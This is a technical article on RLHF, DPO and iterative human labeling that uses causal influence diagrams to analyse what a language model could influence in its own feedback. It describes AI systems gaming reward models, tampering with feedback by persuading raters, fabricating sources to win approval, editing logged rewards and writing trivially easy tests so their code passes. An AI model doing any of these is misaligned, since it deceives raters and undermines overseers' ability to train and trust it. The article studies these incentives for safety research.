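# What a language model can influence in its own feedback: fixed preference data, frozen reward models and fresh human ratings

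## How do the three kinds of preference training work, and where does feedback enter?

Preference training adjusts a language model toward outputs that people judge to be better. It comes after pretraining, where the model learns to predict the next piece of text across a very large body of writing, and usually after supervised fine-tuning, where it learns to imitate good answers. Developers turned to preferences because many of the qualities they want, such as a helpful tone or a sensible level of detail, are hard to write down as rules but fairly easy to recognize in a side-by-side comparison. The best-known version is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) traces it from a 2017 experiment in which people chose between clips of Atari games, through the first applications to language models in 2019, to OpenAI's InstructGPT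 in 2022 and then ChatGPT.

Unlike most training signals, this kind of feedback may be something the model in training can affect. An output can exploit flaws in the program that scores it, or persuade the person who rates it, whose rating may then go into the data for the next scoring program. Whether training would reinforce such effects depends on the order in which developers produce outputs, collect judgments and update the model. Three arrangements are common: training directly on a fixed set of comparisons, reinforcement learning against a scoring model that no longer changes, and repeatedly collecting human ratings of the model's newest outputs.

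### Policies, preference labels and reward models

In reinforcement learning, a policy is a rule that gives each possible action a probability. A language model is a policy if we treat a whole answer as a single action. Given a prompt x, the policy π gives every possible output y a probability π(y | x). Lambert points out that the usual RLHF problem is simpler than classical reinforcement learning, because the next prompt comes from a dataset and does not depend on the last output. This simplification also leaves out any effect an output might have beyond its own score, such as changing its reader's mind.

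Preference training starts with comparisons. A rater, meaning a person who judges outputs for training, sees a prompt with two outputs and picks one. The recorded choice is called a preference label. A dataset of these records is a list of triples, each containing a prompt x, a preferred output y⁺ and a rejected output y⁻. Often a language model, called an AI judge, takes the rater's place.

Comparisons give an order but no amounts, so developers need a way to turn them into scores. Nearly all of them use the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952. It assumes that each output has a hidden score r(x, y), and that the chance of one output beating another depends only on the gap between their scores:

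P(y₁ beats y₂ | x) = exp(r(x, y₁)) / [exp(r(x, y₁)) + exp(r(x, y₂))] = σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂))

Here σ(z) = 1 / (1 + exp(−z)), a curve that rises from 0 to 1. Two outputs with equal scores each win half the time. With a gap of 1, the higher-scoring output wins 73% of the time, and with a gap of 3, it wins 95%. Adding the same constant to every score for a prompt doesn't change these win rates, so the scores have no natural zero.

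A reward model is a network that estimates these scores. Developers typically start from the fine-tuned language model, replace its last layer with one that returns a single number, and train it to minimize the average of −log σ(r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻)) over the dataset. The loss falls as the network scores preferred outputs further above rejected ones. The trained network returns a score for any text, including text unlike anything a rater has compared.

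### The shared objective and the DPO shortcut

Simply maximizing the reward model's score would push the policy toward strange text for which the score is unreliable. Developers therefore subtract a penalty for moving away from the starting model, or reference policy, written π₀ here. The policy's task is to maximize

E[r(x, y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π₀)

where E is the average over prompts and over the policy's own outputs. KL is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, the average of log(π(y | x) / π₀(y | x)) over those outputs, and it measures how far the policy has drifted. The number β sets the price of drift.

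This problem has an exact solution. One can fold the reward and the penalty into a single average, divide by β, and rewrite the result as the divergence between π and another probability distribution, plus a term that π cannot change. A divergence reaches its minimum of zero only when the two distributions are identical, so the best policy is that other distribution:

π(y | x) = π₀(y | x) · exp(r(x, y) / β) / Z(x)

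The formula multiplies each output's reference probability by exp(score/β), then divides by the total Z(x) so that the probabilities add up to 1. An output the reference policy could never produce stays at zero. For any two outputs, training multiplies their odds by exp(score gap/β), so a gap of one point multiplies them by about 2.7 when β is 1 and by about 55 when β is 0.25. Published values of β are often much smaller. Li and Yan (2025), in *Towards Efficient Online Exploration for Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback*, cite best values of around 0.01 to 0.02 for InstructGPT, though values of β are not directly comparable between reward models because the spread of their scores differs.

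Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, used this solution to remove the reward model altogether. Solved for the score, the formula becomes r(x, y) = β log(π(y | x) / π₀(y | x)) + β log Z(x). The total Z(x) is practically impossible to compute, since it runs over every possible output, but it is the same for both outputs in a comparison and cancels when one takes the gap. Putting the gap into the Bradley-Terry formula gives a loss that contains only the policy, the reference policy and the labels:

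DPO loss = −average of log σ( β log[π(y⁺ | x) / π₀(y⁺ | x)] − β log[π(y⁻ | x) / π₀(y⁻ | x)] )

Each training step pushes the probability of the preferred output up and that of the rejected output down, most strongly for pairs that the policy currently ranks in the wrong order. But the loss falls whenever the margin between the two widens, even if both become less likely. Lambert reports that in practice both probabilities often fall, the rejected one further, with uncertain effects on outputs that aren't in the preference data.

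DPO and reward-model training thus have the same optimum when there is no optimization error, as *RLHF Workflow* (Dong, Xiong and colleagues, 2024) notes. The paper also notes that a finite dataset cannot cover all the prompts and outputs a model will encounter. Outside the data, the two methods can give different results, and the order of the steps starts to matter.

### The order of operations in each set-up

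In fixed-data training, developers first sample two outputs per prompt, in the standard setup from the reference policy, and have raters label them. They then fix the dataset and train the policy to minimize the DPO loss on it. During training, the policy computes probabilities for existing text and generates no text that affects its own training. Rafailov and colleagues list avoiding sampling during training as one of the method's advantages, since sampling is slow and takes a lot of compute.

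The fixed outputs often come from other models. Developers reuse public datasets, and according to Lambert, most of the popular ones now contain comparisons in which a strong language model picked the winner. For the open models Olmo 3 and SmolLM3, the preferred outputs came from a 32-billion-parameter version of Alibaba's Qwen 3 and the rejected outputs from a 0.6-billion-parameter version. The stronger model's output was treated as the preferred one, so no rater had to choose between them.

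Training against a frozen reward model begins with the same kind of dataset. Developers fit the reward model to this data and then stop changing it. In each round of the training loop that follows, the policy responds to a prompt, the reward model scores the response, the training program subtracts the drift penalty, and a reinforcement learning algorithm makes high-scoring responses more probable. The standard algorithm has been proximal policy optimization (PPO), which limits how far each update can move the policy. InstructGPT followed this sequence, with about 33,000 prompts for the reward model and 31,000 for the reinforcement learning. People judged outputs before the reinforcement learning began, and the reward model produced every score during it.

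An AI judge can fill the same position. In *Direct Language Model Alignment from Online AI Feedback*, Guo, Zhang and colleagues (2024) sampled pairs of outputs from the current policy, had a separate language model choose between them, and trained the policy on those choices with DPO-type losses. So a run that uses DPO isn't necessarily training on fixed data. A scorer also doesn't have to model preferences. Much recent training on mathematics and code uses a program that checks answers. Such a program is as fixed as a frozen reward model, but it raises different questions because its scores don't come from anyone's judgment.

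Fresh human labeling turns the sequence into a cycle. Raters compare outputs from the current policy, and developers add the new labels to the dataset, update the reward model on it, and train the policy against the updated reward model. The next round uses outputs from the new policy. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) describes how the AI company Anthropic did this for an early assistant. Crowdworkers chatted with recent models and chose between two replies at each turn. The team updated the models roughly once a week for about five weeks and gathered 22,000 comparisons of helpfulness this way. It kept the older data in the mixture and showed crowdworkers several versions of the policy at once, partly because reinforcement learning narrows the variety of a model's outputs. The team collected fresh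 comparisons because its reward models had been trained on few high-quality outputs and were least reliable on the better outputs that the policy was being trained to produce.

In a round of this kind, the reward model stays frozen while the policy trains that week, and new human judgments reach it only at the next update. Any influence the policy has on the raters therefore takes longer to affect its training than any influence it has on the score. Some versions have no separate reward model. *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2026) shows that, for one such algorithm, the reward and policy steps can merge into a single policy update on the growing dataset. New human judgments of the policy's outputs still enter every round.

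It is hard to say how current commercial systems divide their training among the three kinds. Leading models go through many rounds of training that mix methods, and Lambert notes that their developers have not released the full details.

### Three choices behind the word "online"

The labels researchers usually use for these methods, "offline" and "online", are a poor guide to what a model can influence in its own feedback because they combine three separate choices: who or what produced the outputs, who or what judges them, and whether the judge changes during training.

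Tang, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms*, use "online" to mean only that the current policy generates the outputs being compared. They relabeled public comparison datasets with a large "golden" preference model, which stood in for human raters. On the offline branch, they trained a policy directly on the relabeled data. On the online branch, they trained a smaller preference model on the same data, froze it, and used it to rank pairs of outputs from the current policy. Both branches minimized the same loss, which is closely related to DPO's. The golden model supplied no new labels to either branch during training.

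Bai and colleagues, by contrast, use the word to mean that new human data arrives in each iteration and that the preference model changes with it. They note that their usage is unconventional, but the reason they give is that they trained a new model each time instead of continuing to train the same one.

Ordinary RLHF is classified differently under the two usages. Li and Yan class the InstructGPT recipe as offline because developers collected its preference data once. Under Tang and colleagues' definition, it is online because the policy generates the outputs that the reward model scores. *Demystifying the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Greedy Alignment Methods* (2026) agrees with Li and Yan and supplies a useful test: in the offline case, the fitted model does not influence the logged data.

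Other papers fall in between. Dong and colleagues call learning offline when the preference "oracle", an idealized rater, can't be asked for more labels during training. Their own "online iterative" recipe replaces the human rater with a preference model, because human feedback costs more than most open-source groups can afford. In *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*, Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues (2025) treat the difference as one of degree. They vary the number of training steps between updates of the copy of the model that writes the outputs. Updating it after every step is online, never updating it is offline, and updating it every 5, 10 or 100 steps is "semi-online". On open-ended tasks, the same published reward model scored the outputs throughout.

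| Use of "online" | Who produces the outputs | Who or what judges them | Does the scorer change? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tang and colleagues | Current policy | Preference model | No |
| Lanchantin and colleagues | Current policy | Reward model or answer checker | No |
| Guo and colleagues | Current policy | AI judge | No |
| Dong and colleagues | Current policies | Preference model in place of people | No |
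| Li and Yan | Current policy | Rater, treated as an oracle | Yes, every iteration |
| Bai and colleagues | Several recent policies | Crowdworkers, with a preference model between collections | Yes, about weekly |

Two narrower terms avoid this problem. On-policy sampling means training on outputs from the current policy, no matter who or what scores them. Fresh human labeling means collecting new ratings from people on those outputs during training. Every row of the table involves on-policy sampling, at least approximately, but only the last row describes an actual project in which people rated new outputs.

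### Six points in the feedback process

An output might affect several variables that lie between a person's opinion and a change in the policy. We distinguish six of them, called feedback nodes, and the Anthropic project by Bai and colleagues includes an example of each.

The process starts with the rater's state, meaning the beliefs, standards, attention and mood with which a person judges. When one team compared models by crowdworker preference, the gaps between models were smaller than in an earlier experiment. The main difference between the experiments was how the models generated text, but the team also thought workers' expectations might have shifted, since by then they had mostly been talking to better models. In that state, the rater records a label, which can be wrong in ways a quick check would catch. For example, the team's crowdworkers often preferred replies with web addresses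 that did not work, although they had been instructed that lying is not helpful.

Developers select which outputs raters see and which judgments to keep. For part of the Anthropic data, the team used a preference model to choose which replies to show from a larger batch, most often of 16. The team then discarded every comparison in which the worker expressed the weakest available preference. The remaining comparisons formed the preference dataset, which held about 96,000 for helpfulness and 44,000 for harmfulness before the weekly updates began.

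Training on the dataset sets the scorer's parameters, the numbers in the reward model that determine how it scores. An AI judge's written instructions belong to this node too, because changing them changes the scores. The last node is the reward, the number used to update the policy. In the Anthropic project, the reward was the preference model's score minus a very small drift penalty. Instead of an external reward, DPO has an implicit score, β log(π(y | x) / π₀(y | x)), which the policy's own probabilities determine.

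The set-ups differ in when these nodes take their values. In fixed-data training, the raters, labels, selection and dataset are all set before the first update. With a frozen scorer, those four and the scorer's parameters are set before the first update, but each output receives a new reward. With fresh human labeling, all six nodes can take new values in each round. Causal diagrams are needed to work out what a policy could gain by influencing a node, because timing alone does not settle that.

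### A running example

One example can illustrate all three set-ups. A user asks a factual question, and the model can give only three answers. Answer A is accurate and hedged, answer B is confident and wrong, and answer C is like B but also cites a source the model invented.

Answer C has a precedent in a test by Bai and colleagues, who used their preference models to compare two replies to a question about how US presidential elections work. The models strongly favored a reply that claimed to have done a Google search, named a government website and got the number of electors wrong over one that admitted ignorance. Anthropic researchers had written the false reply by hand, and the team suggested that the models failed because they had been trained only on text from language models.

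Before preference training, the reference policy gives A a probability of 0.70, B 0.29 and C 0.01. Raters who see A and B side by side choose B 60% of the time, perhaps because they take hedging as a sign of ignorance. Nobody has compared C with anything. The drift penalty β is 0.25. These figures are invented to keep the arithmetic easy, and they don't include the score a reward model would give C or the choice raters would make if they saw it.

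## How does a causal diagram show what a policy could gain by influencing?

A causal diagram represents variables as nodes, with an arrow from one node to another wherever the first directly affects the second. Following the arrows forward from an output shows which feedback nodes it could affect, and following them further shows whether that effect could reach the reward. A policy could gain by influencing a node only if its output can affect the node and the node can affect the reward. For example, an output may change a rater's mood without this changing any reward, and a reward model's parameters affect every reward even when no output can affect them.

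### Reading a causal influence diagram

Decision analysts devised influence diagrams to help people make better choices. *Agent Incentives* (Everitt, Carey and colleagues, 2021) instead uses them to predict what a machine-learning system will do if training optimizes it for some objective. Its causal influence diagrams have a square decision node for what the system chooses, a diamond-shaped utility node for what it is supposed to maximize, and round chance nodes for everything else. An arrow into a chance or utility node stands for causal influence. A dotted arrow into a decision node, called an information link, shows what the system can observe when it chooses. The arrows may not form a loop, so a repeating process needs a new copy of each variable at every step.

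In the simplest diagram for a language model, the output is the decision and the reward is the utility. The prompt has an information link to the output, and the prompt, the output and the scorer's parameters all have arrows to the reward. To calculate anything, we also need a function for each chance and utility node that gives its value from its parents and some random noise. The policy supplies the rule for the decision.

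Everitt and colleagues use a content recommender as their main safety example. The recommender picks posts, the posts affect the user's opinions and clicks, and the opinions also affect the clicks. Its designers want posts that suit the user's interests, but the recommender could also get clicks by showing posts that stir up strong emotions, if emotional users click more predictably. Everitt and colleagues call this an instrumental control incentive on the user's opinions, meaning that the decision-maker could gain utility through its decision's effect on that variable.

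The formal definition isolates one route from the decision to the utility. Let U be the utility under an optimal policy, and let U[X as under d] be the utility when everything stays the same except that the variable X takes the value it would have had under another decision d. There is an incentive on X if, for every optimal policy,

E(U[X as under d]) ≠ E(U)

where both averages are conditional on what the decision-maker observed.

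Suppose that in the running example the reward is the rater's approval. The rater approves of the hedged answer A 40% of the time and of a confident answer 60% of the time, or 80% if they believe that a source supports it. The best policy returns answer C, with its made-up source, and earns 0.8 on average. If the rater still saw C but had the belief about sources that they would have had after reading B, which cites nothing, the average would drop to 0.6, so there is an incentive on that belief. Suppose that C also gives the rater a wrong idea about the topic that doesn't affect the rating. Swapping out that idea leaves the average at 0.8, so the idea is a side effect and there is no incentive on it.

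*The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward, MacDermott and colleagues, 2024) uses the same distinction to define intention. In one example, Bob burns down his garage for the insurance money and also destroys Alice's car. If Bob were sure to get the money anyway, he would have no reason to start the fire, but he would still have one if Alice's car were sure to be destroyed. The paper proves that intention, defined this way, has the same graphical test as an instrumental control incentive. It also points out that a diagram can represent either what an agent believes or how the world works. For preference training, it is more natural to read the diagram as showing how the world works, since rewards change a policy whether or not the model has beliefs about where they come from.

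### What a path proves

A diagram with one decision admits an instrumental control incentive on X if and only if a directed path runs from the decision through X to a utility node. If no path leads from the decision to X, then X has the same value under every decision, and swapping in its value under d changes nothing. If no path leads from X to the utility, the swap can change X but not the utility. In both cases the two averages are equal, so there is no incentive.

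If a path is present, the diagram "admits" an incentive, which means only that some choice of functions for the nodes would create one. The real functions may be different. For example, a rater might read the invented source and ignore it. Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2021), in *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*, conclude that a diagram can establish the absence of such goals but never their presence. They note that their warning about tampering does not apply to an agent whose reward function already gives the maximum reward everywhere, because such an agent has nothing to gain from changing the function.

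*Agent Incentives* lists further limits. The test does not measure how strong an incentive is, so it can't show whether the gain from influencing a rater would outweigh the drift penalty, or whether honest answers would earn more reward. Causal diagrams are also poorly suited to relationships that change over time. And one has to know the arrows in advance, so a conclusion of "no incentive" is only as reliable as the claim that an arrow is missing. In preference training, one can check the training code to see whether a reward model's parameters change during a run, but finding out whether an output changes a rater's standards requires evidence about people.

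### A published diagram of reward modeling

Everitt, Kumar and colleagues (2019), in *Modeling AGI Safety Frameworks with Causal Influence Diagrams*, drew diagrams for a range of proposals for building safe advanced AI. One of the proposals was reward modeling, where an agent learns a reward model from human feedback while it interacts with its environment. At each time step i there is a state Sᵢ, an action Aᵢ, a reward Rᵢ and a piece of feedback Dᵢ. Two equations determine the arrows that matter here:

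Rᵢ = M(Sᵢ | D₁, …, Dᵢ₋₁)

Dᵢ = G(S₁, A₁, …, Sᵢ, Aᵢ; Θ)

M is the reward model, trained on all the earlier feedback. G is the process by which people produce feedback, and Θ stands for their preferences, which the agent cannot observe directly.

The first action can affect the second reward in two ways. The action can change the world along the path A₁ → S₂ → R₂, and the reward model scores the result, as its designers intended. The action can also change the feedback along A₁ → D₁ → R₂. That feedback trains the reward model, which then scores the next state differently. The diagram therefore admits an incentive on the feedback. The paper leaves out a node for the reward model for simplicity. Adding it back gives A₁ → D₁ → reward model → R₂, so the diagram also admits an incentive on the reward model's parameters.

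The diagram optimistically assumes that actions can change what people report but not what they prefer, since no arrow leads into Θ. In a post for the series *Towards Causal Foundations of Safe AGI*, Ward, Everitt and colleagues instead put the person's preferences on the path from the AI's behavior to human feedback. People have to observe a behavior before they can evaluate it, and what they observe may affect them. They add that the incentive to influence preferences exists even in a single interaction, though the effect is stronger over longer ones. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024) formalizes this idea by replacing the single reward function of standard reinforcement learning with one for each condition a person might be in, and letting the AI's actions change that condition. A person can then evaluate the same event differently depending on what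 came before.

For a language model, the path through the state in the 2019 diagram shrinks to output → reward, because an output doesn't affect the next prompt. The path through the feedback remains only if raters label outputs that the policy produces during training. If raters finished their work before training began, the arrows from actions to feedback disappear, leaving a diagram for a frozen scorer.

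The published diagram closest to fixed-data training is the same paper's diagram of supervised learning, in which a system learns to match given answers. The system's answer and the correct label both have arrows to the reward, but no arrow runs from the answer to the label. The diagram would need that arrow if, for example, the system predicted stock prices and traders acted on its predictions. The system could then forecast that a company will be worthless in a week, cause a panic that bankrupts the company, and get full marks for accuracy. There appears to be no published set of diagrams that compares all three kinds of preference training, but one can assemble it from these parts.

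### Gaming and tampering

A path from outputs to feedback is not bad in itself, because developers want good answers to earn good labels, and a rater who learns something true from an answer may judge later ones better. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* distinguishes reward gaming from reward tampering. In reward gaming, an agent gets a high reward from an unchanged reward process without doing the intended task. In reward tampering, the agent inappropriately influences the reward process itself. Feedback tampering is a type of reward tampering in which the agent influences how people train or update its reward function.

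The paper uses a small grid world to illustrate tampering. An agent earns rewards by pushing objects into a goal area. The designers want it to collect diamonds, but the initial reward function mistakenly rewards rocks. If the agent walks past the user, the user corrects the mistake. Two floor tiles also switch the reward for rocks and the reward for diamonds between −1 and +1. An agent that maximizes its total reward sets both to +1 and then collects both rocks and diamonds. It would have been gaming, rather than tampering, if the designers had accidentally assigned a high reward to some useless arrangement of objects and the agent had produced it.

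Whether an influence counts as tampering depends on conditions that designers take for granted, such as that the agent won't avoid the user. It also depends on what one calls the reward function, so one has to identify the scorer before classifying a failure. If an unchanged reward model gives answer C a high score because its made-up sources look like real ones, the policy is gaming the scorer. If C persuades a rater and the mistaken label goes into the training data for the next reward model, that is feedback tampering. If the rater's approval were itself the reward, the same deception would be closest to what the paper calls tampering with the reward function's input, meaning that the reward function receives false information about the situation. The paper treats input tampering as a special case of gaming. None of these labels implies that the model has a plan.

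These results are about online reinforcement learning, where an agent learns while it acts in the environment that computes its rewards. Everitt and colleagues expect many of them to carry over in some form to training that separates data collection from learning, but leave the details for later work. Those details include most of the cases between training on fixed data and updating weekly with new labels.

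### Learning a reward function that actions can steer

When an agent learns its reward function while also maximizing it, some paths through the feedback can do more damage than others. *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) defines two standards for such a learning process, which it describes as a rule that assigns probabilities to reward functions given the full history of actions and observations.

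A process is uninfluenceable if facts about the environment determine the reward function and the agent's history only provides evidence about those facts. In symbols, there must be probabilities P(R | μ) for each reward function R in each possible environment μ such that, for every history h,

P(R | h) = Σ P(R | μ) · P(μ | h)

where the sum runs over all the environments. In the causal diagram, the arrow into the reward function comes from the environment and not from the history.

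A process is unriggable if the agent's choice of policy does not change the reward function it learns on average. Every uninfluenceable process is unriggable, but some unriggable processes can still be influenced.

In the paper's example, a child asks one parent whether to become a banker or a doctor and adopts the answer as their goal. Banking is the easier goal and gives a reward of 10, while medicine gives 1. The learning rule never changes, but its properties depend on what the parents are likely to say.

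| What the parents would say | Expected reward from asking the mother | Expected reward from asking the father | Kind of learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both "banker" or both "doctor", equally likely | 5.5 | 5.5 | Uninfluenceable |
| All four combinations equally likely | 5.5 | 5.5 | Unriggable but influenceable |
| Mother "banker", father "doctor", for certain | 10 | 1 | Riggable |

If the parents always agree, there is a fact about which career is right, and asking either of them reveals it.

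If all four combinations are equally likely, the choice of parent doesn't change the averages, but the answers don't reflect a single underlying fact. Suppose the environment is one where the mother would say "banker" and the father "doctor". If the child asks the mother, the child becomes certain of banking, although the father's answer is still unknown. The formula can give that certainty only if banking is the right career in this environment. If the child asks the father instead, the same argument makes medicine the right career. Both can't be true, so the process is influenceable.

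If the child knows in advance that the mother will say "banker" and the father "doctor", the child learns nothing by asking and simply picks a career by choosing which parent to ask. Armstrong and colleagues then add a penalty of 1 for asking the mother, whichever career results. The child still asks her, because 10 − 1 = 9 is more than the 1 from asking the father, even though asking her is now the worse choice by the standards of both careers. In a grid-world version, an agent that knew both parents would say "doctor" learned to avoid asking them. It left its career undecided and went for the banker's money, which earned a nominal reward of 4.9 but was worth −0.1 by the standard its parents would have given it.

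An agent can also manipulate an unriggable learning process. In a chess example, a coin toss decides whether the agent plays white or black, and the agent is supposed to be rewarded if its own side wins. Before the toss, the agent can swap the goals so that it is rewarded if its opponent wins. The probability that its goal will be a white win is one half with or without the swap, so the process is unriggable. The agent still swaps, because losing on purpose is much easier than winning.

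The paper warns that a learning process that people can modify while it runs will almost certainly be riggable. Fresh human labeling is such a process. A frozen reward model is trivially uninfluenceable because the policy can't change which reward function it faces, but that function can still be wrong. If it overvalues answer C, it does so whatever the policy does. The analysis assumes an agent that knows the causal graph and chooses its whole policy to maximize the reward it ends up with. Whether training pushes a language model in the same direction depends on how the training algorithm assigns credit.

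### Three questions for every set-up

For any effect that an output could have on a feedback node, we can ask:

- **Path:** Does a directed path run from the output through the node to a reward?
- **Credit:** Does the path end in a reward that this update credits to the output?
- **Sampling:** Does the policy ever sample outputs that use the path?

If the answer to any of these is no, the update doesn't directly reinforce the output for that effect. If all three answers are yes, such reinforcement is possible but not guaranteed, for the same reason that a path in the diagram allows an incentive but doesn't guarantee one.

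A policy's incentives depend on which rewards the algorithm credits to each action, and these may not include every reward the action affects. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) prove this in *MONA* with the incentive test. Ordinary reinforcement learning trains each action on the rewards from that step to the end of the episode, so the policy has incentives to influence all the later states and rewards. If the algorithm credits an action only with the reward and the overseer's approval at its own step, those incentives disappear, even if the action still affects later states and rewards.

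The paper also tested this on a language model that wrote test cases for a programming problem and then wrote code to pass them. The model learned to write correct but trivially easy tests when the reward for the code also counted toward the test cases, but not when each step earned only its own reward. In theory, the model still had an incentive to influence the person who approves the current step, for example by making that person think an action will turn out well.

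The reward that a policy influences must also be the one the training update uses. *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations*, an essay on what training selects for, describes an AI that edits the reward recorded in its log files. Training doesn't favor this behavior unless the edit also changes the reward used in reinforcement learning.

In standard RLHF, an output gets no credit for its effect on later scorers. If a rater's label for it changes the reward model, the benefit goes to outputs in the next round. *Explaining and Preventing Alignment Collapse in Iterative RLHF* (2026) uses the name "parameter-steering gradient" for the term that would account for the policy's effect on the reward model's later training. Ordinary "myopic" RLHF leaves this term out.

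Sampling is the most practical of the three questions. An algorithm that learns from the policy's own outputs can't directly reward an output that never appears. Answer C has a probability of 0.01 under the reference policy, so 100 samples would have a 63% chance of including it. If its probability were one in a million, a run with one output for each of InstructGPT's 31,000 reinforcement learning prompts would have about a 3% chance of producing it. *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* suggests that many current models finish reinforcement learning without adopting certain reward hacks because they never tried them, even though training would have favored the hacks. This explanation is plausible, but the essay doesn't test it. If it's right, the absence of these hacks after one training run is weak evidence that they would be absent after longer runs or in models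 that explore more.

*Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) draws a similar distinction. It calls an incentive present if a behavior would improve performance, revealed if the learner would learn the behavior given enough capacity and experience, and pursued if the learner actually does it. Credit helps determine whether an incentive is revealed. Sampling, limited capacity and chance can each keep a learner from pursuing a revealed incentive.

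### One output or the whole policy

The answer about credit can depend on which decision node we choose. Improving the next round's reward model doesn't raise the reward for a single output in this round, but it can raise the rewards for similar outputs that the policy will probably produce in the next round. If we treat the whole policy as the decision, its outputs in both rounds are among its effects, and the path policy → first outputs → labels → reward model → later rewards ends in a reward that counts. The framework in *Agent Incentives* permits both choices, since its single decision can represent one action or the selection of a policy.

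*Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs* (2023) shows a decision and the rule that produces it as separate nodes in one diagram. Its example is Newcomb's problem, a thought experiment in which a predictor fills a box or leaves it empty depending on what it forecasts a player will choose. The player's choice comes too late to affect the box, but the player's disposition affects both the choice and the box's contents. Similarly, a model's output can't change labels that raters have already recorded, but the model's tendency to produce such outputs may have shaped the earlier ones they labeled.

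The right choice of decision node depends on what the training process responds to. *Discovering Agents* (2022) proposes treating a variable as a decision if the mechanism that sets it adapts because of the variable's effects. An ordinary policy update adapts to differences between outputs under the same scorer, so the single output is the better decision node. The whole policy is the better choice when a procedure compares entire policies after each has had time to affect its own feedback.

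Krueger and colleagues tested whether learners trained only on their current reward would act to raise later ones. An agent plays a version of the prisoner's dilemma against its own previous move. Defecting always adds half a point to the current reward, and having cooperated on the previous move adds a full point. Steady cooperation therefore earns more per move (0) than steady defection (−0.5), but a learner that counts only the current reward should defect, and a simple reinforcement learning algorithm did. The researchers then added population-based training, an outer loop that runs many learners in parallel and regularly replaces the worst 20% with copies of the best. With large populations, the learners often came to cooperate, although each one still trained only on its current reward. The outer loop compared the learners by scores that their past behavior had already affected.

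Language-model developers do something similar when they train several versions of a model and keep the one that people rate highest. Even if the gradient updates don't reward a model for changing a rater's standards, this selection could favor a version that changed them.

A learner can also go wrong without an outer loop. In the same test, the Q-learning algorithm, again counting only current rewards, cooperated 80 to 90% of the time in three of five runs. Because the agent tended to repeat its moves, cooperative moves usually followed other cooperative moves and appeared to earn more reward than they did. Repeated rounds of RLHF could produce a related effect. If raters prefer answers like C in one round and the updated reward model scores them higher, the next update will make them more probable, even though no answer is credited with changing the reward model.

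Research on "performative" learning studies loops like this, where deploying a policy changes the environment it then faces. *Achieve Performatively Optimal Policy for Performative Reinforcement Learning* (2025) writes the reward as a function of the deployed policy and distinguishes optimal policies from stable ones. An optimal policy gets the highest reward once its own effects on the environment are included. A stable policy is the best response to the environment it has produced, taking that environment as given. Existing methods that retrain repeatedly aim for stability, so they don't optimize the policy's influence on its own rewards. *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (2025) applies the theory to the reward model instead of the policy and notes that a standard convergence guarantee generally fails, because a small change in the reward model can produce a very different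 policy. Convergence doesn't ensure a good result either, since *Explaining and Preventing Alignment Collapse in Iterative RLHF* finds that myopic RLHF converges to a misaligned equilibrium.

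## What can a policy influence when it is trained on a fixed set of preferences?

While a policy trains with DPO on stored comparisons, it cannot influence the labels, the raters or the dataset. It generates no outputs for anyone to judge, so training cannot reinforce the effects of its outputs. Training can still go wrong, because it copies the raters' mistakes and can raise the probability of answers that nobody has compared.

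### The diagram and the gradient

Since the policy produces no outputs during the run, the natural decision node is the set of probabilities it gives to the stored outputs. The utility is the DPO loss with its sign reversed. Two chains of arrows lead to the loss:

- rater's state → labels → dataset → loss
- policy → probabilities of the stored outputs → loss

The diagram also has arrows from the selection step to the dataset and from the reference policy to the loss. No arrow runs from the policy to the raters, the labels or the dataset. The diagram is adapted from the published diagram for supervised learning, with preference labels in place of correct answers.

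The gradient of the loss shows the same thing. A gradient is the direction in which a small change to the policy's parameters raises the loss fastest, and each training step moves the parameters the opposite way. If r̂(x, y) stands for the implicit score β log(π(y | x) / π₀(y | x)), the gradient that Rafailov and colleagues derive is

−β · average over the dataset of { σ(r̂(x, y⁻) − r̂(x, y⁺)) · [∇ log π(y⁺ | x) − ∇ log π(y⁻ | x)] }

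The term in square brackets makes the preferred output more likely and the rejected one less likely. The factor σ(…) sets the size of the step. It starts at 0.5 for every pair, because the policy and the reference are identical then. It rises to 0.88 if the rejected output's implicit score is 2 points higher than the preferred output's, and falls to 0.12 if it is 2 points lower.

The training objective is an average over the stored dataset. In reinforcement learning, it would be an average over the policy's own outputs, so each update would change which outputs are scored next. With fixed preferences, updates to the policy don't change the next batch of comparisons, and the gradient has no term for the policy's effect on a label.

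By the path test from the previous section, the policy has no incentive to influence four of the six feedback nodes: the rater's state, the labels, the selection step and the dataset. The fifth node, the scorer's parameters, is a special case because the policy controls its own implicit scores. But training is meant to change those scores, and they lower the loss only by agreeing with labels that the policy cannot change. The sixth node, an external reward, does not exist in this set-up.

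### What happens to answers A, B and C

In the running example, the dataset contains many comparisons of the accurate answer A with the confident, wrong answer B, and B wins 60% of them. The loss is lowest when the implicit scores reproduce this win rate, which requires B's score to exceed A's by log(0.6/0.4) = 0.405. Dividing by β = 0.25 gives 1.62, so training multiplies the odds of B over A by exp(1.62) = 5.06, raising them from 0.29/0.70 = 0.41 to 2.10.

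The labels say nothing about C, the answer with the invented source. Any probability for C gives the same loss, as long as A and B share the rest in the right ratio:

| Policy | A | B | C | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.70 | 0.29 | 0.01 | 0.693 |
| One optimum | 0.32 | 0.67 | 0.01 | 0.673 |
| Another optimum | 0.16 | 0.34 | 0.50 | 0.673 |
| Another optimum | 0.03 | 0.07 | 0.90 | 0.673 |

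Even with the drift penalty, a policy that gives C a probability of 0.90 is the correct solution for a reward function that scores C about 1.9 points above A. None of the labels rules out that reward function.

What happens to C in practice depends on how the model generalizes. If the policy were a lookup table with one adjustable number per answer, training would lower A's number, raise B's by the same amount and leave C's unchanged, and C would end up at 0.0103. But in a neural network, all answers share parameters. C resembles B, so an update that favors B may also favor C, and no comparison in the dataset would correct this.

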